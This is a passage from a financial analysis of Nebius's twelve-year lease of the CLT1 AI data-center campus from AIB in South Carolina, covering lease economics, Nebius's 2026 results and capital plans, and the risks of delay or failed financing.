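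Nebius hasn't said who will use CLT1. Microsoft's capacity is in New Jersey. Meta's dedicated capacity starts most of a year before the first hall in South Carolina is due, although later parts of Meta's capacity could go there. The site would also suit smaller customers. At $25 million per megawatt per year, a customer spending $1 billion over two years would need 20 megawatts, a little less than one hall.

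### Building, renting and using partners' hardware

Nebius is building some of its capacity itself on its Missouri and Pennsylvania campuses. It also plans a new data center in Finland, according to ServerNews' *Nebius наращивает мощности в Европе, строя и арендуя дата-центры* (2026). On its own campuses, Nebius pays for the land, the power connection, the building and the computers. It takes the loss if construction runs late or over budget, but it keeps the building and never has to negotiate a lease renewal.

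When Nebius leases instead, a developer finds the site and raises most of the money. Nebius buys the computers and pays rent for many years. The developer normally bears any cost overrun, but a delay hurts both sides because the developer collects no rent and Nebius has nowhere to put its computers. The AIB agreement is this kind of lease, but Nebius also bears some of the construction risk because it might not recover all its advance payments if AIB failed to finish.

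Since July 2026 Nebius has also had a model in which partners finance and own the hardware. Nebius presumably runs the cloud service, finds the customers and shares the revenue. The partner loses money if the chips become obsolete early, unless Nebius has guaranteed it a minimum payment. Nebius earns less from each megawatt but avoids paying for the hardware, its largest expense.

Nebius's own figures indicate how large that expense is. ServerNews reports that Nebius expected revenue from comparable contracts of one to three years to match its capital spending after 19 months, down from 22 months in the previous quarter. At $25 million of revenue per megawatt per year, 19 months brings in about $40 million per megawatt, the same as Columbia Business School's estimate for the computing equipment alone. AIB has budgeted $16 million per megawatt for the building, so a company that paid for both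 would spend more than a quarter of the total on the building.

This gives Nebius a strong reason to let someone else build. Building CLT1 itself would cost Nebius about $800 million and save it $74 million to $98 million in first-year rent. The same $800 million would buy equipment for 20 megawatts, which would bring in about $500 million a year at current prices. Electricity and other costs would take some of that, and the equipment would wear out long before a building did, but the difference is large. The comparison only works if Nebius has somewhere to install the extra equipment, so it needs to rent more space as it buys more chips.

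Opening sooner is worth even more to Nebius than the saving on construction. At $20 million to $25 million per megawatt a year, 50 megawatts would bring in $83 million to $104 million a month, roughly as much as AIB would collect in a year. A landlord who could open one month sooner would therefore be worth considering even at a much higher rent.

AIB could offer a site that already had 40 megawatts of service and a contract for 65. Nebius needs sites with power because missing power connections have pushed some of its planned capacity into 2027, according to *Bauverzug* (2026), a German market report. AIB lacked money and experience, but Nebius may have judged that those were easier to find than power.

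### The other leases

Nebius signed or negotiated several other leases in 2026. The table sets four with a published size side by side.

| Landlord | Site | Megawatts | Reported | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenergy | Hüüru, Estonia | 22 | August | Signed agreement |
| AIB | Moore, South Carolina | 50, IT | 30 September | Binding, for 12 years |
| DataVolt and Humain | Oxagon, Saudi Arabia | Up to 50 | October | Preliminary framework |
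| Mega Or | Israel | 134 | 30 November | Lease signed by a Nebius subsidiary |

In Britain, Nebius has also taken space from Vantage in Newport and from Kao Data in Harlow, north of London.

The Saudi project has the same stated capacity as CLT1 but is much less certain. Oxagon is an industrial district of Neom, the new city that Saudi Arabia is building on the Red Sea. Nebius would be the anchor customer there, the main tenant around which a developer plans a campus, according to ServerNews' *Nebius арендует до 50 МВт в дата-центре в городе будущего Неом* (2026). The framework is preliminary and sets a maximum of 50 megawatts, so Nebius could end up taking far less or nothing.

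Mega Or's 134 megawatts may not be comparable with AIB's 50. Mega Or's $880 million budget would pay for only 80 megawatts at its expected cost of $11 million per megawatt. The 134 megawatts could be total grid power or include capacity that Mega Or will add later. If the computing capacity is 80 megawatts, the Israeli lease is 1.6 times the size of CLT1 rather than 2.7 times.

CLT1 is thus a mid-sized lease, but AIB's inexperience makes it more unusual. AIB has yet to build its first data center, while Vantage runs data centers in several countries and Greenergy already operates the one near Tallinn where Nebius is taking space.

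### CLT1's share of Nebius's power

Nebius measures its expansion in *contracted power* and has repeatedly raised its target. In November 2025 it aimed to have 2.5 gigawatts by the end of 2026, up from 1 gigawatt. By June the target was more than 4 gigawatts, and in August Nebius raised it to 5. It had already contracted 4 gigawatts when it reported its third-quarter results.

The 65 megawatts of utility power at CLT1 is 1.6 percent of 4 gigawatts and 1.3 percent of 5 gigawatts. If Nebius counts only the 50 megawatts that reach the computers, the shares fall to 1.25 and 1 percent. The four leases in the table total only about 256 megawatts, or 6 percent of 4 gigawatts, even with all of the uncertain Saudi capacity included.

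Sources define contracted power differently. SiliconANGLE (2025) called it a metric for tracking data center sites under construction, which would have excluded CLT1 on the day of the announcement. ServerNews describes it as power under supply contracts and warns that Nebius's data centers won't necessarily use that much. Nebius evidently includes rented sites, because Volozh named Estonia and the United Kingdom among the places where contracted capacity had grown. CLT1 would probably count too, but the announcement came on the last day of the quarter, so Nebius may not have added it to the 4 gigawatts yet.

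Much of this power won't run any computers for years. When Nebius was aiming for 2.5 gigawatts of contracted power, it expected to have only 800 megawatts to 1 gigawatt connected by the end of 2026, according to Converge Digest. CLT1's 65 megawatts would be 6.5 to 8 percent of that. This share is a better measure of how much a working site this size would matter to Nebius in 2026, but CLT1 won't be working until at least the end of 2027, when Nebius should have much more power connected.

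The site will add very little to Nebius's 2027 revenue. If the first hall opened on 1 October 2027 with every rack running, it could earn about $156 million that year at $25 million per megawatt. That is little more than 1 percent of the $12 billion to $13 billion Nebius expects. AIB may well open the hall later in the quarter, and Nebius will still have to install its racks. In 2028, a full CLT1 could earn the equivalent of 8 to 10 percent of Nebius's expected 2027 revenue, although Nebius's total should have grown by then.

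### Fast growth, late buildings

Nebius reported its third-quarter results on 12 November 2026, six weeks after the AIB announcement. Revenue was $980.8 million, almost seven times what it was a year earlier and 68 percent more than in the second quarter. Nebius spent $7.3 billion on property, equipment and intangible assets that quarter, more than seven times its revenue.

Nebius's operations made a profit of $50.4 million, but the company still had a net loss of $37.5 million. 金融界's *股价跳水！Nebius(NBIS.US)全年营收指引不及预期、明年资本开支指引超400亿美元，难缓AI支出融资担忧* (2026) attributes the loss to financing. Interest cost $112.5 million, and Nebius took a one-time charge of $49.5 million when holders of its convertible notes exchanged them for shares.

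Interest at that rate comes to $450 million a year. If Nebius pays an average of 5 percent, it would owe about $9 billion. This estimate is rough, because convertible notes often carry lower rates and companies can leave some interest on unfinished buildings out of the expense. Nebius has kept borrowing. Besides July's $775 million loan secured on GPUs, it increased another debt raise to $5 billion in the summer and later obtained a $3.5 billion facility from Citi.

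The next table compares what Nebius told investors in August and November, in billions of dollars.

| | 2026, as of August | 2026, as of November | 2027, as of November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 3.0–3.4 | Reportedly about 3.1 | 12–13 |
| Capital spending | 20–25 | 27 | 40–45 |
| Customer prepayments | More than 9 | 10 | 17–20 |

The cut to 2026 revenue is small, since $3.1 billion is still within the August range, but it implies a sharp slowdown. Nebius took in $1.96 billion in the first nine months, according to Telecompaper's *Nebius revenue jumps 571 percent to USD 981 million in Q3*, which leaves about $1.14 billion for the fourth quarter. Quarter-on-quarter growth would then fall from 68 percent to 16 percent.

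It also makes Nebius's August target of $7 billion to $9 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026 look unattainable. If annualized revenue means December's revenue multiplied by 12, Nebius would need at least $583 million in December. It would then have to take in less per month in October and November than it did in the third quarter, which is hard to believe for a company still adding capacity.

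The delays behind the cut are directly relevant to the AIB deal. Nebius said that some third-party colocation capacity, or space in other companies' data centers, would not arrive until the first half of 2027. This includes later phases of the New Jersey project, which serves Microsoft. Management said the affected customer contracts remain in force, so Nebius expects to earn the revenue later. It must still pay for equipment and borrowing in the meantime.

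Nebius expects prepayments, borrowing against contracts and its own cash to cover 75 to 85 percent of its capital spending in 2027. That leaves $6 billion to $11 billion to find elsewhere. Although Nebius is renting the CLT1 building, it still needs roughly $2 billion of equipment to use it. That is equivalent to around 5 percent of the 2027 budget, though some of the spending may fall in 2028.

### For and against small landlords

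Nebius's managers are in effect betting that many landlords can deliver capacity faster than Nebius could alone. The sold-out capacity and large prepayments are good evidence that extra buildings would be profitable. Investors agreed in August, when the shares rose 34 percent after the second-quarter results, as SiliconANGLE's *Nebius shares jump 34% on continued AI infrastructure demand* (2026) reported. But this is mostly evidence of demand, and it is little help in predicting whether a small developer can finish on time.

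Renting from many companies reduces the harm from any one failure. If AIB never finished CLT1, Nebius would lose about 1.5 percent of its contracted power and perhaps some of its prepayment. A delay in New Jersey, by contrast, affects one of its two largest customers. Spreading capacity across small sites helps less when the same problem affects all of them. Developers in South Carolina and Israel may be waiting for generators from the same manufacturers, and if lenders became wary of AI, most of Nebius's smaller landlords would struggle to borrow at the same time.

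By November investors were more worried about the cost. *Nebius Plans to Spend More Than $3 for Every $1 of Revenue* (Phillips, 2026) reports that Nebius's shares closed at $107.13 on 16 November, 30.7 percent below their level before the third-quarter report. The spending plan and the delays both give investors reason to doubt Nebius, but the delays are better evidence against relying on landlords because they occurred at third-party sites. They don't prove that Nebius would have been quicker on its own, since a missing grid connection delays a building whoever owns it. CLT1, at least, already has a power supply.

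The fixed rent is less dangerous to Nebius than it appears. Nebius would pay AIB about $88 million a year on average, and electricity might cost another $40 million at full load. Rent and power together would take 10 to 13 percent of the $1 billion to $1.25 billion the campus could earn each year. Prices for AI computing could fall by four-fifths and Nebius would still cover both, though it would lose heavily on the chips. If Nebius rented a full gigawatt of IT capacity at CLT1's estimated first-year rate, it would owe $1.5 billion to $2 billion a year, roughly 11 to 16 percent of its expected 2027 revenue.

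The length of the lease is a more serious concern. Nebius assumes that its computing equipment lasts five years, and it sells some of its capacity on contracts of only one to three years. Chips installed at the start of 2028 would reach the end of their assumed life in 2033, when Nebius would still have about seven years of rent to pay. It would then need to spend heavily on replacements, install them in halls that AIB had designed around 2027 hardware, and find customers for them.

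## What could delay or end the project?

If the project ends, it will most likely be because AIB could not raise the money. Problems with permits, equipment or building work are more likely to delay the project than end it. AIB has some advantages, above all a site that already has power, but it has never built a data center and its delivery dates have already moved.

### Delivery dates

The table shows the dates that AIB gave in 2026.

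| AIB's statement | First hall | Second hall |
|---|---|---|
| Press release, 27 May | One new building by late February 2027 | Not mentioned |
| Presentation, 20 October | Fourth quarter of 2027 | Fourth quarter of 2027 |
| Investor update, 22 October | August 2027 | December 2027 |
| Press release, 16 November | Fourth quarter of 2027 | First quarter of 2028 |

The May date was for a smaller project, so only the last three rows are comparable. In less than four weeks, AIB moved the second hall's date from the end of 2027 to early 2028, a delay of anywhere from a few days to almost four months. EconoTimes, which covered both the October presentation and the November release, gives no reason for the change. AIB may have run into a problem, or it may only have added slack to the schedule.

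According to Quartr, AIB designs its sites to be ready 12 to 15 months after the customer signs, which would be the last quarter of 2027 counting from 30 September 2026. The first hall is still due within that range, but the second is now due up to three months after it. The range is AIB's target, since the company has no finished projects to base it on.

### Permits and neighbors

AIB can't pour foundations without permits. In October its managers said local permits were in process. A project like this normally needs approval for demolition, grading, drainage, the buildings and their electrical systems. The diesel generators may also need an air permit. Local officials often approve groundwork first, which would let AIB start while they reviewed the rest of the design.

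AIB's main advantage here is that the site is already zoned for industrial and data center use, according to AIB Data Centers' August quarterly report. If that is right, AIB doesn't need elected officials to approve a change in land use. Such votes give opponents their best chance to stop a data center. In September 2025, Google withdrew a $1 billion project near Indianapolis minutes before the city-county council was due to vote it down, according to Baystreet.ca's *$130 Billion in AI Data Centers were Just Blocked*.

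Even if a site is zoned for a data center, a lawsuit can make lenders wait, including one the developer goes on to win. Nebius faced a zoning challenge over its planned 300-megawatt campus in Birmingham, Alabama, until a judge dismissed it on 29 May 2026, according to Ad Hoc News.

Neighbors of CLT1 would have most reason to complain about noise. AIB is removing the fans that cooled thousands of mining machines, but the new halls will need large outdoor cooling units and diesel generators, which technicians must run regularly to test. If AIB had to meet a stricter noise limit after ordering this equipment, it might have to add sound barriers or replace some of the units.

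A permit delay could also hold up the financing, and AIB would then lose time on the building and the loan at once.

### Financing

AIB's managers hoped to have the financing by about 22 December 2026, but a short delay would not by itself make the first hall late. AIB's schedule allows ten months for that hall. If AIB could do little before the loan closed, it would need the money by the end of February 2027 to hand over the hall on 31 December 2027. It has already started dismantling the mining site and paid deposits on equipment, which may give it a few more weeks. If the loan closed in May, the first hall would probably slip into 2028.

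WhiteFiber's experience in North Carolina suggests that a signed lease doesn't guarantee a quick loan. WhiteFiber had planned to start billing Nscale for the first half of its campus on 30 April 2026, according to Converge Digest. *WhiteFiber closes $310 million note sale* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that the project financing for that campus still hadn't closed in late August. WhiteFiber had just raised $310 million by selling notes convertible into shares, and about $180 million of that remained after fees and a payment to restructure older debt. AIB is much too small to raise that much while it waits for a lender.

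Rising costs could also widen AIB's funding gap. US data center construction costs have risen 13 percent, about three times the normal rate, according to Turner & Townsend figures in International Business Times' *US Data Center Construction Costs Surge 13%* (2026). The consultancy partly blames accelerated building schedules, and AIB's schedule is accelerated. AIB gave its $800 million budget in October, so that figure probably already includes most of the rise. But if AIB had fixed the price of only half the work and the price of the rest rose another 13 percent, it would need $52 million more.

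Lenders will also look at AIB's legal position. Its subsidiary Signing Day Sports is one of many companies named in three proposed class actions over alleged manipulation of small companies' shares. AIB says the complaints contain no specific allegations of wrongdoing by Signing Day Sports. These lawsuits are a minor risk because the separate company for CLT1 should help protect the project from any damages.

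### Power

The utility is due to begin delivery under the new contract by 15 December 2026. If it took longer to provide the full 65 megawatts, the delay would mainly threaten the second hall. The first hall might not be affected, because a hall with 25 megawatts of computing needs about 32.5 megawatts in total at AIB's planning ratio of 1.3, and the existing connection already supplied 40 megawatts to the miners.

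Under the agreement that BlockchAIn filed in June, the utility can't start delivering power until it has ended an October 2021 contract with a company called BPV Power Alpha. That contract probably covered power for the mining site, which opened in 2022. AIB expected its old supply contract to expire at the end of September 2026, so this condition is unlikely to delay the project.

AIB must start taking power by mid-June 2027, but the deadline moves later if bad weather, a court order or another cause beyond either side's control delays delivery. AIB would struggle to argue that a lack of money was such a cause, so the deadline could become a serious danger if the whole project stalled.

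Lenders may be more concerned about who holds the power contract. One Blockchain, the old hosting subsidiary, signed it, but AIB CLT1 LLC will borrow the money. A lender that wants security over the whole project will probably ask AIB to transfer the contract, and the utility would normally have to agree.

AIB has also relied on a company under common ownership, which arranged a $2.06 million letter of credit to back AIB's old power contract with the utility. In August, AIB was taking over that letter of credit and expected to finish by the end of September. The new contract requires more security, and AIB may now have to provide it alone.

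### Equipment and construction

AIB had ordered the equipment with the longest delivery times by 22 October. It had paid deposits and secured places in the suppliers' queues, according to Quartr. This is one of its better reasons for confidence, since a developer that waited for its loan before ordering probably could not open in 2027. But suppliers usually require further payments as they build the equipment. If the financing is late, AIB may have to either spend its remaining cash to keep its places or lose them to other buyers.

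AIB had started dismantling the old site by October. Most of the construction is still to come, and the two halls will need the same crews. Electricians who finish a room in the first hall can move to the matching room in the second. This saves money, but if the first hall takes three months longer than planned, the second will probably be late as well, even if all its equipment has arrived.

AIB also has few people who have done this before. Christopher Iannacone, who leads construction, has more than 25 years of experience and has overseen more than 3 gigawatts of data center capacity, according to BlockchAIn. But the chief operating officer, who signed the power contract alongside the chief executive, left in August. AIB can hire experienced contractors, but its own staff still have to settle disputes between them and approve changes quickly.

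### Delays at other sites

The closest precedent is Core Scientific's site in Denton, Texas, which the Bitcoin miner was converting into an AI data center for CoreWeave. In November 2025, CoreWeave cut its revenue forecast for that year from $5.15–5.35 billion to $5.05–5.15 billion because an outside developer was late. The customer waiting for the capacity accepted a later schedule, so CoreWeave still expected to earn the money eventually.

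Nebius had a similar problem a year later, when outside landlords delivered space late, which contributed to its lower 2026 forecast. Tech.eu reported the delays in *Nebius sees profits leap, hit by data centre delays* (2026). Both companies work with much larger developers than AIB, so experience and money don't guarantee that buildings will be ready on time. These cases don't show how often such projects run late, because data halls that open on time rarely make the news.

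### If a hall is six months late

If a hall opened six months late, AIB would have to wait for about $18.5 million in rent, based on the estimated first-year rent of $74 million for the whole campus. On the terms assumed earlier, it would also owe Nebius about $15 million in rent credits. Six more months of interest on half of a $550 million loan, at 8.5 percent, would add nearly $12 million. Together, the credits and interest would cost more than the cash AIB had in September. Its financing therefore needs to include a reserve for delays, which further increases the amount it has to raise.

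Nebius would miss much more revenue than AIB would. At the prices Nebius quoted in August, 25 megawatts would bring in $250 million to $313 million in six months. The rent credits would replace only about a twentieth of that revenue. If its customers agreed to wait, Nebius would earn most of the revenue later, as CoreWeave expected to. But the chips for one hall would cost about $1 billion. If Nebius had already bought them, they would lose about a tenth of their assumed five-year life in storage. Nebius could avoid much of this loss by putting them in another building, if it had one with enough power.

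The project lender would probably lose nothing from a six-month delay, as long as AIB could keep paying interest. The preferred investors would be owed more but would have to wait longer to be paid.

### If the financing never closes

AIB's shareholders would lose the most if AIB never got its loan. The company would have spent much of its cash on deposits and site work, and it might have to refund money to Nebius. It also couldn't easily go back to hosting miners, because it has begun to dismantle the site. Its 65-megawatt power connection would be worth $25 million to $36 million at the prices buyers paid for other powered sites in 2026 ($385 to $550 per kilowatt). That assumes AIB could transfer the power contract and the ground lease to a buyer.

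AIB could also sell the whole project to a larger developer before running out of money. The buyer could take over the company set up for CLT1, along with its lease and equipment orders, and get a site that already has a tenant. Nebius would probably have to approve the sale, but it would have good reason to prefer a landlord that could pay for the building. The project might therefore continue under a new owner even if AIB failed to raise the money.

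If nobody took over the project, Nebius would have to find 50 megawatts of capacity elsewhere. It would lose time and perhaps some of the money AIB had already drawn from escrow.

### If Nebius no longer needs the space

Nebius can't leave just because its plans have changed, unless the lease gives it a right that neither company has disclosed. If AIB delivered on time, Nebius would owe about $1.06 billion in rent over 12 years even if it left the halls empty. It could try to sublet the space if the lease allowed that.

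If the data hall were late but demand for AI computing were strong, Nebius would probably accept the delay and wait for the space. If demand had fallen, it might end the lease instead, provided the delay was long enough to meet the contract's conditions. AIB's lenders should therefore care about the termination deadline at least as much as the size of the rent credits.

Singh reports in *Nebius powers past estimates as customers race to secure AI computing power* that Nebius was still winning larger contracts and raising its prices in August 2026. If demand weakens, Meta's commitment to buy up to $15 billion of additional capacity gives Nebius some protection. Nebius (2026) announced in March that this commitment covers certain upcoming data centers, which may not include CLT1.

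If Nebius stopped paying after the halls opened, AIB would keep the deposit and look for a new tenant. At 2026 rents, it could probably charge the new tenant more. AIB's August report puts recent large leases in the main North American markets at $140 to $160 per kilowatt per month, compared with the $124 that Nebius probably pays in its first year. AIB's managers also said that five or six prospective tenants were looking at each of its secured sites, though this interest is not binding.

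But rents might well have fallen by then. To repay a $540 million loan over 20 years, AIB would need rent of about $95 per kilowatt per month, 23 percent less than the estimated first-year rent. Below that, AIB would have to add its own money or ask the lender to accept less. While the halls stood empty, AIB would earn no rent and still owe nearly $5 million a month in loan payments.
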